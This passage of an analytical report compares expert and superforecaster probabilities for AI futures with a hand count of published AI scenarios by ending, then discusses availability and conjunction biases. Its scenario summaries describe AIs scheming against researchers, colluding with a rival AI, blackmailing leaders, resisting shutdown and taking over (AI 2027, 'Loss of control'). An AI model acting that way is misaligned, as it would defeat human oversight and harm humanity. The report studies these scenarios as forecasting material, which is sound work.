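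The same experts expected plenty of harm in middling futures. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. The median expert also gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040. As with other dystopias, counting such a world as a catastrophe would lower the probability of a middling future.

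### How large an impact by 2040

LEAP's main question about AI's overall effect uses the Technological Richter Scale. In April and May 2026, panelists spread their probability for 2040 like this on average:

| AI's impact by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Below Level 8 | 30% | 34.5% |
| Level 8, technology of the century (electricity) | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9, technology of the millennium (agriculture) | 24% | 23% |
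| Level 10, technology of the epoch (the rise of humans) | 11% | 8.5% |

This scale measures the size of AI's impact, but it can still set a rough limit on how likely the extremes are. Human extinction or a lasting utopia would surely matter at least as much as agriculture did, so either would be at Level 9 or 10. Experts gave those two levels a combined 35%, which leaves at least 65% for a middling world in 2040. The limit is rough because AI at Level 8 might still help somebody start a pandemic that kills a billion people.

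The true probability of a middling outcome could be much larger than 65%, since scholars still argue about whether even agriculture made the first farmers' lives better or worse. If all of Level 9 counts as middling, the experts give middling outcomes 89%. People who think middling worlds are temporary could accept every number in the table, because 2040 is soon.

Forecasters have raised their estimates since the Forecasting Research Institute first asked this question in the summer of 2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In 2025, superforecasters most often picked "technology of the decade" as the likeliest level. By 2026 they most often picked "technology of the century", and the share of experts picking it had risen from 38% to 53%. So far, many of those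 who changed their minds have moved towards the level of electricity, which is well within the middle. Another rise of the same size would start to put more of their probability on Level 9.

Between the two surveys, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by that much, changes that partly cancel out in the averages. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement among them and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

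### Richer, healthier and about as happy

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a survey from June and July 2026 that is the best evidence from LEAP on how good the outcome would be. With rapid AI progress, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050, compared with 1.65 million with slow progress and about 2.5 million in 2023. American life expectancy, now 79, would reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. Rich countries' economies would grow by 5% a year in 2050, more than double the recent rate.

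Yet the forecasters expected people to be hardly more satisfied with their lives. The world's average rating was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most of the groups' median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI progresses. No group's median was above 6.1 in any scenario. Forecasters pointed out that the rating had barely moved through the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. Some also expected the new wealth to go to a few people, or expected AI to leave many without a sense of purpose.

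These forecasts describe a middling future in some detail. A world rated 5.6 is well inside the range from 4 to 8 that the 2023 project used for moderate well-being. But 5.6 is only the forecasters' median, which doesn't show how likely they think catastrophe or utopia is. Someone who gives 10% to catastrophe, 15% to utopia and 75% to a world much like ours will also answer 5.6. The rating may also be a poor measure of utopia, because people judge their lives by what they think possible, and their standards rise. If ratings stay flat while millions of people survive malaria, a reasonable person could still say the world has become much better.

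### The vote on 2030

LEAP has three scenarios for the speed of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. In 2025, the average expert's answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

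The institute at first presented these figures as the probabilities of the three scenarios. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that panelists had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would pick each scenario at the end of 2030. Predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from giving her a 55% chance of winning. Panelists who expect a unanimous vote may also not know how to answer. If a panelist sees a 51% chance that everyone will call progress rapid and a 49% chance that no one will, the most likely share is 100% but the average is 51%, and the question doesn't make clear which to write down.

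Even for people who write down the average, the share equals the probability only under special conditions. Let $p$ be the chance that rapid progress is truly the best match, $a$ the share of the panel that would then choose it, and $b$ the share that would choose it by mistake if another scenario fitted better. The expected share is

$$v = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

If the panel never makes mistakes, $a$ is 1, $b$ is 0 and the share is the probability. But suppose that 80% of the panel would recognise the right scenario and 10% would choose each of the wrong ones. Then an answer of 23% for rapid progress implies a probability of about 19%, 28% for slow progress implies 26%, and 49% for moderate progress implies 56%. With these invented error rates, the published figures understate the probability of moderate progress by about seven points.

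The Forecasting Research Institute changed its wording, and its *Introducing LEAP* post and its report now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors, who was not stating the institute's official position, still defended treating the answers as probabilities that reality will best match each scenario. Because the question asks people to predict their peers' later judgment, the institute can reward accuracy on something that no instrument could settle. The same author said that the question was never meant to capture extreme possibilities, meaning progress slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one. The author added that futures of middling probability were interesting and underexplored, and that LEAP was supposed to fill this gap. The remark is about speed, but it shows that at least one forecaster shares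 the worry that people neglect the middle.

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, while the author replied that some panelists thought AI had already reached it. Two people can give the same answer and expect very different worlds if one thinks a scenario describes nearly human-level AI and the other thinks it describes what AI can already do. Partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability evenly across the options offered, may also have pulled the three answers towards a third each.

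### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used the same three scenarios but asked people for the probability of each, which avoids most of the confusion about votes. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Swedroe based his complaint about extremes on this survey.

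On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters gave slow progress 45% and rapid progress 13%. All the groups considered rapid progress least likely. Individuals differed a great deal, and the middle half of the economists' estimates for moderate progress ranged from 32% to 65%.

Growth forecasts are more useful here, because a moderate speed of progress is weak evidence about welfare. The median economist expected the 2.5% annual growth that Swedroe cites to hold in the late 2040s too. If progress up to 2030 is rapid, that forecast rises only to 3.5%, which would double the economy in about 20 years instead of 28. AI experts expected 5.3% in the same scenario. Karger and colleagues describe the economists' forecasts as large changes with historical parallels. The growth resembles that of the years after the Second World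 War, and the low labour force participation resembles the rate before women entered paid work in large numbers.

One percentage point of extra growth may seem strangely little from AI that surpasses people at most tasks. Some economic models imply that growth would feed on itself and accelerate enormously if AI could automate both production and research. Erdil and Besiroglu, whom Karger and colleagues cite, give about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. The economists in the survey were also far from certain, and their typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s with rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%. As in the AI Impacts survey, some may have pictured a weaker AI than the one described.

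When Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in experts' long-run forecasts, more of it came from disagreement about how highly capable AI would affect an economy than from disagreement about how soon it will exist. An expert can be convinced that AI will soon do nearly everything and still expect ordinary growth, because they expect laws, customs, scarce energy and slow organisations to limit its economic effects.

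### The five worlds on Metaculus

Metaculus, where volunteers post probabilities and the site combines them, has the forecasts closest in form to a list of scenarios. One of its questions asks which of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds will come about:

- In **AI-Fizzle**, progress runs out of steam fairly soon. AI still matters, but it disappoints people who expected a revolution.
- In **Futurama**, AI brings a revolution as large as the industrial one, remains a tool in human hands and mostly improves life.
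- In **AI-Dystopia**, AI is about as capable as in Futurama, but it serves surveillance, destroys jobs and entrenches a small elite.
- In **Singularia**, AIs improve themselves until they are almost godlike, and they use their powers to give people a life of abundance.
- In **Paperclipalypse**, AIs become just as powerful and wipe humanity out, perhaps while pursuing some goal that has nothing to do with us.

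In mid-2025, the forecasts stood at 11.8% for AI-Fizzle, 27.1% for Futurama, 24.7% for AI-Dystopia, 20% for Singularia and 16.5% for Paperclipalypse. The size of the middle depends mostly on what one does with the dystopia:

| Worlds that count as middling | Share |
|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle, Futurama and AI-Dystopia | 64% |
| AI-Fizzle and Futurama | 39% |
| Futurama and AI-Dystopia, leaving AI-Fizzle out altogether | 59% |
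| Futurama alone, leaving AI-Fizzle out altogether | 31% |

The last two rows exclude AI-Fizzle, in case it doesn't qualify as a future with advanced AI, so their figures are shares of the remaining 88%. Middling futures therefore get most of the probability on Metaculus only if they include AI-Dystopia, which stretches the word "middling" even if the definition allows it.

The 64% is only weak confirmation of the 68% from AI Impacts, because both lists have three middling answers out of five and an even split would give 60% on either. Metaculus forecasters gave the worst outcome 16.5%, compared with the researchers' 9%, and gave the best outcome slightly less than the researchers did.

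### Why distant questions attract weak forecasts

Metaculus scores its forecasters when a question resolves, and nobody will know for decades which of the five worlds came about. Until then, a careless forecast won't lower its author's score. The boundaries between the worlds are also vague enough that two honest judges could disagree about whether they were living in Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

Prediction markets have this problem in a form that one can calculate. On a market such as Manifold, where people trade mostly with play money, a share in an outcome pays 1 if the outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.20 looks like a probability of 20%. Suppose a trader thinks the true probability is 30%, and the question resolves in 25 years. Her expected gain from buying at 0.20 is 50%, but spread over 25 years that is only

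$$\left(\frac{0.30}{0.20}\right)^{1/25} - 1 \approx 1.6\%$$

a year. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, she wouldn't pay more than $0.30/1.04^{25}$, or about 0.11. She will leave the wrong price alone, and so will everybody who agrees with her. With play money the alternative is to bet on questions that resolve next month, which is usually more attractive still.

Extinction makes matters worse, because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen. A trader who cares only about winnings should therefore bet as if Paperclipalypse were impossible. If Metaculus forecasters had done this and spread its 16.5% proportionally over the other four worlds, the middle would have come to 76% instead of 64%, even though nobody's beliefs about the future had changed.

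Anyone can open a market on Manifold, and its creator normally decides how it resolves. Two markets on the same five worlds may therefore have different deadlines, different judges and different small groups of traders. Their prices can stay far apart for years, whereas in busy markets that resolve next week, traders would buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one until the prices met. A large gap between the long-running markets would be better evidence about the markets than about AI.

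### When forecasters have been wrong about AI

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's abilities. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions from the 2022 tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, but not on AI, where superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7% and domain experts had given it 24.6%. Both groups had underestimated how quickly AI would improve on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts.

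LEAP's experts also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. A commenter pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the previous four leaders had solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than it looks in percentages, though it still beat the forecast by a wide margin.

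None of this directly tests the forecasts about the middle, which also depend on a judgement about how AI of a given ability will affect people's lives. LEAP's conditional forecasts show how much an error about speed would matter if that judgement is right. The panel puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, so an expert who was sure of slow progress but saw rapid progress would have overestimated the chance of all other outcomes by 8 points. As for very good outcomes, the panel expects rapid progress to leave life satisfaction almost unchanged. By their own estimates, the forecasters could be completely wrong about capabilities and still be right that a middling future is the most likely.

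The 2023 project supports the same conclusion. Its two groups agreed almost exactly on the chance of powerful AI by 2100, but their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. One of the best questions they found for narrowing the disagreement by 2030 was whether evaluators would see AI copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

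But an error about capability can come from a broader assumption that affects other forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which would lead a person both to underestimate next year's test scores and to expect a middling century. If that assumption has failed repeatedly on the questions that have resolved, we should trust it somewhat less on the ones that haven't. It is hard to say how much less, because test scores can jump in a few months, while hospitals, courts and labour markets rarely change that fast.

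People will be able to check some of the conditional forecasts fairly soon. The median economist forecasts growth of 3.3% a year in 2025–2029 if AI matches the rapid scenario by the end of 2030. If it does, government statistics will show whether that forecast was close. A large miss in either direction would be the first real evidence about how well these forecasters understand the effects of very capable AI.

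## How often published scenarios depict middling worlds

AI researchers gave a middling future a 68% chance. To calculate the gap between that figure and the share of published scenarios that depict such a future, we also need to know the share. People who call these scenarios rare have not counted them, and nobody seems to have published a count of how AI scenarios in general end. Reviewers have sorted AI stories by theme, purpose and field, so getting a number requires picking some scenarios and classifying them by hand.

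### What reviewers have counted

The largest of these surveys, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* by Stephen Cave and Dihal, covers 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. It sorts the hopes and fears in these works into four matching pairs. People hope for much longer lives and fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work and fear becoming redundant. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires and fear that people will then stop needing each other. They hope for power over others and fear that the machines will rise up.

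None of these eight categories fits a mixed future. A novel in which AI cures cancer and puts half the shops in town out of business would appear under both a hope and a fear. So even if we knew how many works fell into each category, we couldn't tell how many depict a middling world.

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* more directly supports the claim that middling scenarios are rare. It describes popular portrayals in the English-speaking West as either exaggeratedly optimistic or melodramatically pessimistic. That description is based on the judgement of participants at four workshops in 2017 and 2018, which brought together more than 150 experts, rather than on a count. One speaker had analysed a collection of over 100,000 film subtitles and found that control of AI, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI, though a film about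 losing control may well end with people regaining it.

Other writers think middling accounts are common. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a chapter on methods for studying the subject, says that visions of AI often tend toward extremes but calls more nuanced perspectives "plentiful and varied". Academic computing has produced many of them. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) screened 555 records, nearly all from the main digital library of computer science, and kept 59 papers that used scenarios to explore the effects of new technology. AI was the main subject of 21 of these papers, 20 of them published in 2022 or later.

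Only 10 of the 59 papers used scenarios mainly to anticipate threats. In 22, researchers used them to learn what people need and value, with scenarios about, for example, a voice assistant that gives older people health information or software that helps journalists spot deepfakes. These researchers take for granted that society will carry on. Their scenarios are middling in a rather empty sense, because they leave open what AI does to humanity. Including or excluding them can greatly change the share of published scenarios that depict middling worlds.

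Studies of a single genre have a similar limitation. *Imagining the future of artificial intelligence in education* (2024) covers a hundred stories by researchers but sorts them by hopes and concerns about teaching.

Globaia's *How It Could Go* comes closest to mapping the outcomes. It plots 34 AI futures by how much control people keep and how well they fare, and says that most involve surrendering control. However, eight of the 34 are routes to an AI takeover rather than separate outcomes. If "most" means 18 of the 34, and those 18 include the eight routes, then only 10 of the other 26 futures involve surrendering control.

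### Ten endings from one think tank

The set from the Centre for Future Generations is a good place to start counting, because its stories are long enough to classify. Each of its five scenarios begins in mid-2025 and splits into two endings:

| Scenario and ending | Story stops in | How things stand | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau: A bright winter | Early 2029 | After a crash in AI shares, AI is one more useful tool | Middling |
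| Plateau: Decentralised mayhem | Mid-2029 | Hacking is constant, and trust is low | Middling |
| Big AI: The agent economy | Late 2028 | Growth rises a little, and many office workers struggle | Middling |
| Big AI: Silicon blackmail | Late 2028 | A few American firms can cripple Europe's economy | Middling |
| Diplomacy: Licensed utopia | Late 2032 | A treaty keeps AI safe, and growth is rapid | Hard to classify |
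| Diplomacy: Unstable pause | Mid-2031 | The US and China run powerful research AIs in secret | Middling |
| Arms race: Hot war | Mid-2028 | The US and China are at war over Taiwan | Hard to classify |
| Arms race: Multipolar world | Late 2029 | Three rival blocs keep a shaky truce | Middling |
| Take-off: The cognitive revolution | Late 2032 | AI runs an economy of abundance | Utopia |
| Take-off: Loss of control | 2196 | AIs rule, and 220 million people remain | Catastrophe |

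Six of the ten endings are clearly middling, but all six are disruptive. The think tank considers non-disruptive futures unlikely and says there is no business-as-usual scenario. In "Decentralised mayhem", for instance, hackers strip the safeguards from a freely available model, and ransomware overwhelms retailers and local governments. The European Union sets up a cyber police force, and small firms have to buy protection from the companies whose models caused the trouble.

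Whether an ending is middling depends largely on what AI can do. In "Plateau" and "Big AI", where AI still needs human supervision, all four endings are middling. Neither ending is middling in "Take-off", where AI learns to improve itself. This fits the view that superintelligence would push the world to an extreme, but it is evidence only of what four authors found natural to write.

Both "Take-off" endings count as extreme. In "The cognitive revolution", people are healthy and rich and most countries pay a basic income, but nobody can follow what the economy is doing any more. This ending is extreme whether readers see it as a utopia or, because they think people have permanently lost control, as a catastrophe. In "Loss of control", AIs kill or blackmail the world's leaders and build a successor that takes over. The survivors live in comfort and flawless health, but they are never allowed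 to leave safe zones that together cover an area about the size of North America. This is still a catastrophe, because humans have permanently lost control.

Despite its name, "Licensed utopia" is hard to classify. In it, the United States, the European Union, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty that lets only licensed companies build the most powerful AI. These companies submit to inspections and pay a 25% tax, which the treaty countries divide by population and need. The world economy eventually grows 7% a year, cancer research advances quickly, and governments redistribute wealth on a large scale.

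However, unemployment rises where workers have little protection, and a handful of firms hold the licences. A country outside the treaty tries to steal a model, and two researchers give up secrets under blackmail. Growth of 7% a year, which doubles an economy in about ten years, would be astonishing for the whole world, but China grew faster than that for decades without becoming a utopia. The definition also requires flourishing to last, and the treaty has been in force for little more than a year when the story ends. So "middling" fits better, though someone who gives more weight to the medical advances and the growth could fairly disagree.

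"Hot war" is hard to classify for a different reason, which is that it doesn't show how the war ends. Chinese troops land on Taiwan. Both armies have largely automated their chains of command, so retaliation takes seconds, and drone swarms sink aircraft carriers within hours. China bombs American data centres. The story stops after the United States strikes back and warns that it will treat any further attack on the data centres as a nuclear first strike.

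This counts as a catastrophe by the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold only if the war goes on to kill more than a tenth of humanity. The Second World War killed about 3%, so even a terrible conventional war would probably fall short, but a large nuclear war might not. If a reader thinks the war has a 30% chance of passing the threshold, the scenario counts as 0.7 of a middling future, though most readers will remember it as a disaster.

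The stopping dates matter for the other endings too. All six plainly middling stories stop by mid-2031, and the only story that continues into the next century ends in catastrophe. "Unstable pause" ends just as the two governments start racing to get what they can from their research AIs, so another chapter might easily have made its ending no longer middling.

### A tally of 39 futures

The best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. China steals one of its models, and both governments fear losing the race. In late 2027, researchers find evidence that the newest AI is working against them, and a small committee must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using the AI, which designs a successor loyal to itself, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 kills nearly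 everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee slows down and builds AIs whose reasoning people can read. Poverty and many diseases disappear, and people begin to settle the solar system, but the committee controls the AIs that make this possible.

This report counts the happier ending as a utopia because the material improvement is radical and the story suggests that it will last. But it is a close call, since the ending would be middling if concentrated power outweighs those gains, and the totals by readership depend on the choice.

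Kokotajlo's earlier *What 2026 Looks Like* goes year by year from 2022 to 2026. Chatbots become popular, propaganda becomes more effective, and the internet splits into regions with different rules about what people may say. Its world is clearly middling when the story stops. But Kokotajlo explained at the time that he had meant to continue until he reached something like a singularity, extinction or utopia, so the story is the unfinished beginning of an extreme scenario.

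*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a scenario that ends in catastrophe without any dramatic event. Companies, governments and audiences each replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better. Institutions then have less and less reason to serve people, until humanity can no longer change course. For many years, someone living through this would probably think the future had turned out middling.

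Aaronson and Barak's list adds five worlds. Two are plainly middling, and the dystopia might count as a third. The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible outcomes in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and only one is plainly middling. In it, a superintelligence prevents anyone from building another and otherwise interferes as little as possible. This is much like the one exception thezvi allowed when he argued that HLMI can't have a neutral effect. Two of Tegmark's other outcomes might also qualify. In one, people confine a superintelligence and use it for good or ill, and in the other, a police state bans research that could lead to superintelligence. Most of the remaining nine involve human extinction, rule by machines, or some kind of utopia.

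The Foresight Institute, which promotes hopeful visions of technology, describes two futures for 2035 in *AI Pathways* (2025). In one, people build powerful but limited AI tools instead of independent agents. In the other, they spread power widely and develop defensive technologies first. Both are much better than the present, but it is debatable whether they count as utopias.

Notable additions in 2026 include the British Government Office for Science's updated set of scenarios. We count the four in which progress slows or continues as middling. We are uncertain whether the one in which AI takes off also counts, because the set stops in 2030.

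| Work | Year | Futures | Plainly middling | Middling at most | Signs of readership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Life 3.0* | 2017 | 12 | 1 | 3 | Bestselling book |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | 2021 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Press interest years later |
| Aaronson and Barak | 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Questions on forecasting sites |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Debate among AI safety researchers |
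| *AI 2027* | 2025 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Wide press coverage, and the US vice president |
| Centre for Future Generations | 2025 | 10 | 6 | 8 | None known |
| *AI Pathways* | 2025 | 2 | 0 | 2 | None known |
| *A Medium Scenario* | 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None known |
| Government Office for Science | 2026 | 5 | 4 | 5 | Meant for civil servants |
| Total | | 39 | 15 | 24 | |

Few of these works give probabilities. Aaronson and Barak decline to give any, as does the Government Office for Science. The think tank's scenarios include none, and the *AI 2027* team stated its odds outside the story.

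The table omits three well-known works because they don't describe an outcome we can classify. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that AI could match human researchers by 2027 and that the American government will take charge of the effort to build it, but he leaves open how it ends. The OECD's four trajectories (2026) describe what AI can do in 2030, with little about how people fare. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a proposal rather than a prediction.

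Between 15 and 24 of the 39 futures are middling, or 38% to 62%. If forecasters put a 68% probability on middling futures, the gap between that probability and this share is 6 to 30 percentage points, much smaller than complaints about the missing middle suggest.

The sample is only an illustrative set of nine works that someone interested in the subject would be likely to come across, and a different nine would give a different figure. Adding the 21 AI papers from the computing review, as if each contained a single middling future, would raise the lower estimate from 38% to 60%. The works also aren't independent. The Centre for Future Generations thanks Kokotajlo, Hobbs and Docherty for advice or feedback on its scenarios, and Hobbs and Docherty went on to write the OECD's. Correcting for resemblance, as climate researchers do, would mean giving some of these works less weight.

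### Middling in 2030, extreme in the long run

The total hides a big difference between near and distant futures. *Life 3.0*, Aaronson and Barak's worlds, *Gradual Disempowerment* and the think tank's story of 2196 look furthest ahead. Only three of their 19 futures are plainly middling, and six at most:

| Futures | Number | Plainly middling | Middling at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that look furthest ahead | 19 | 16% | 32% |
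| All others, nearly all of which stop by 2035 | 20 | 60% | 90% |

AI Impacts asked about the long run, so the first row is the fair comparison for its 68%. That gap is 36 to 52 points. Scenarios set in the near future should be compared with near-term forecasts, which put the chance of a middling outcome close to 100%. Even if AI progress is rapid, LEAP's median expert gives only a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030. The near-term gap is about 10 to 40 points, because writers include extremes that forecasters consider very unlikely so soon.

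Much of the dispute about the missing middle mixes these two time frames. Middling accounts of 2030 are easy to find, but accounts of 2100 or later in which AI has become very powerful and life is still a mixture of good and bad are scarce, even on lists meant to cover every possibility. But twelve of the long-run futures in this sample come from Tegmark, so one more list like his could change the percentages considerably.

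### Counting readers instead of futures

A scenario that a million people read affects public expectations more than one that a few hundred officials read. Let $r_j$ be the number of readers of work $j$ and $s_j$ the share of its futures that are middling. If readers pay equal attention to all the futures in a work, the middling share of what people read is

$$\frac{\sum_j r_j s_j}{\sum_j r_j}.$$

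There are no comparable readership figures for these works, so the best one can do is to see how the answer depends on them. Suppose that *AI 2027* has $k$ times as many readers as each of the other eight works, and that those eight have equal numbers:

| Readers of *AI 2027* compared with each other work | Middling share if its happier ending is a utopia | Middling share if its happier ending is middling |
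|---|---|---|
| The same number | 43% | 49% |
| 10 times as many | 22% | 49% |
| 50 times as many | 7% | 50% |

The middle column counts only plainly middling futures. If *AI 2027* has ten times as many readers as each of the other eight works, the middling share falls from 38%, when each future counts equally, to 22%, and the gap from the 68% forecast grows from 30 points to 46. If the happier ending of *AI 2027* counts as middling, the story's popularity hardly changes the share, because half of what its readers see is then middling. The readership-weighted share therefore depends heavily on how one classifies a few pages of one story. It is also unrealistic to assume that the other eight works have equal readership, since *Life 3.0* was a bestseller, and only one of its twelve futures is plainly middling.

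Still, institutions do publish middling scenarios. Of the 15 futures from the British government and the Centre for Future Generations, 10 are clearly middling, compared with none in *AI 2027*. They include an AI slump that leaves useful tools behind, a continent that depends on a few foreign companies, and a truce that nobody trusts. For the years around 2030, the gap exists more because people read other scenarios than because middling ones are missing. For the long run, it is mostly due to a lack of middling scenarios, since those from the institutions end too early to fill it.

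The stories' end dates only partly explain the difference. *AI 2027* has nearly everyone dead in 2030, before the "Unstable pause" ending finishes. *AI 2027* also forecast much faster AI progress than the think tank assumed in most of its scenarios.

### Why middling futures go unwritten or unread

According to the Royal Society, storytelling favours conflict, and a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull story. This explains the shortage of utopias well, but it explains the shortage of middling futures much less well, because plenty goes wrong in them. A standoff in which three American companies threaten to leave Europe, for example, has both villains and victims.

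Stories about middling worlds usually lack a clear ending, whereas extinction leaves nothing more to tell and utopia settles everything. "Multipolar world" closes with the hope that tamper-proof chips will make the truce safer in two years, and a reader may feel that the story has been interrupted. This explanation fits the texts, but nobody seems to have tested it, for instance by asking readers to compare stories that differ only in how conclusively they end.

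Money and habit may also keep extreme stories in circulation. The Royal Society quotes Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, on why studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier ones: "Originality cannot be economically modelled." Newspapers under time pressure use familiar pictures, so British articles on AI safety tend to carry an image of the Terminator. Both examples come from experts' experience and concern films and newspapers. A think tank that puts a report online faces much less commercial pressure.

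There is some direct evidence that people use extreme stories as a shared shorthand. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none studying science or engineering, about the distant future of AI and robots. When asked to imagine a very bad future, many named a film, and about a third of the sample used a title in place of a description. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, so these images had reached well beyond its fans. The students described good futures briefly and abstractly, mentioning things such as better healthcare and more security.

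A person describing a middling future has no such title to use and must explain it from the beginning. This is an inference from the interviews, not a finding. Vicsek and Pinter asked students to describe a positive future, a negative future and, separately, the future they expected, but never asked them to describe a mixed future regardless of how likely it was.

A simpler and better-supported reason is that authors write about what worries them, as several have said. Kokotajlo and Lifland wanted to help people prepare for a danger they took seriously, while Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect a middling future, refuse on principle to write scenarios. Public intellectuals may add to the imbalance. Fergnani, a scholar of corporate foresight, complains that their visions of AI range from merging with machines to human extinction, often without systematic analysis. These examples don't establish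 how common such motives are.

Some people may not write about middling futures because they already assume one. *How digital will the future be?* (2023), an analysis of scenarios that researchers developed largely in response to climate change, reports a complaint that many people in computing assume a single likely future, much like the present. In these studies, researchers often include a business-as-usual scenario as a baseline for comparison. Writers of AI scenarios could do the same, but they would have to decide what "usual" means for a technology that changes every few months, since a baseline that froze AI at today's level would soon be out of date.

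It is plausible that people share dramatic stories more than dull ones, but nobody seems to have tested this directly on AI scenarios. Two stories with Kokotajlo as lead author offer a rough comparison. *What 2026 Looks Like*, which stops in an ordinary year, attracted little attention outside a small community when it appeared, while *AI 2027*, which ends in extinction or abundance, reached the vice president. But *What 2026 Looks Like* came out before ChatGPT, when few people cared about the subject. *AI 2027* also had a popular blogger to improve the prose and an author whose earlier predictions had already made him famous. Any of these differences could explain its success, regardless of the ending. A fairer test would be a middling story by the same team, with the same editing and publicity.

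## What reading scenarios does to a person's sense of likelihood

Someone who finishes *AI 2027* may think an AI takeover more likely than before, worry about it more, or want governments to do more to prevent it, and any of these changes can happen without the others. The complaint that scenarios mislead depends mostly on the change in perceived likelihood. The probabilities of catastrophe, utopia and a middling future must add up to 100%, so if stories make the first two seem more likely, they make the third seem less likely. Decades of experiments on other subjects suggest that stories can shift readers' estimates in this way. Experiments on AI are fewer, and most measure attitudes instead of probabilities.

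### How a story makes an event easier to imagine

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman named this shortcut the availability heuristic in *Availability* (1973) and studied it in experiments with 877 people. It usually works, because common things are easier to recall, but other things affect recall too. In a later experiment, reported in their *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), students estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would find in four pages of a novel. Their median answer was 13.4. Other students estimated how many seven-letter words would have "n" as their sixth letter, and their median was 4.7. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so the second count can't be smaller, but words ending in "ing" are easier to think of.

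Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled many studies of one version of this effect, in which people judge by how easy it feels to produce examples, and found that the feeling of ease explains only part of the effect.

No AI takeover has happened, so nobody can recall one. For such events, Kahneman and Tversky described a related shortcut, the simulation heuristic. People try to imagine a path from the present to the event, and the more easily they can do so, the more likely they think the event is. A good scenario gives them that path. One interviewee in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a similar point about books by Tegmark and Bostrom, saying that their "wonderful stories" make it easy to talk about superintelligence, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

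*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment run before the 1976 American presidential election. Some of the 97 students imagined Jimmy Carter winning, and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Students were more likely to predict the victory they had imagined, although neither group had learned anything about the candidates. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found the same effect for events in people's own lives. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime afterwards thought it more likely to happen to them. Imagining an event also affected what people later agreed to do.

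### Detail that lowers the probability and raises the estimate

Adding details to a story lowers its probability but can make it feel more believable. Tversky and Kahneman called the resulting mistake the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known example is Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about discrimination. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller.

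They found the same mistake in forecasts. In 1982 they asked 245 students and 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, about events that might happen in 1983. Some people judged an outcome on its own, and others judged the same outcome together with a possible cause:

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged | Outcome alone | With the cause |
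|---|---|---|---|---|
| A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
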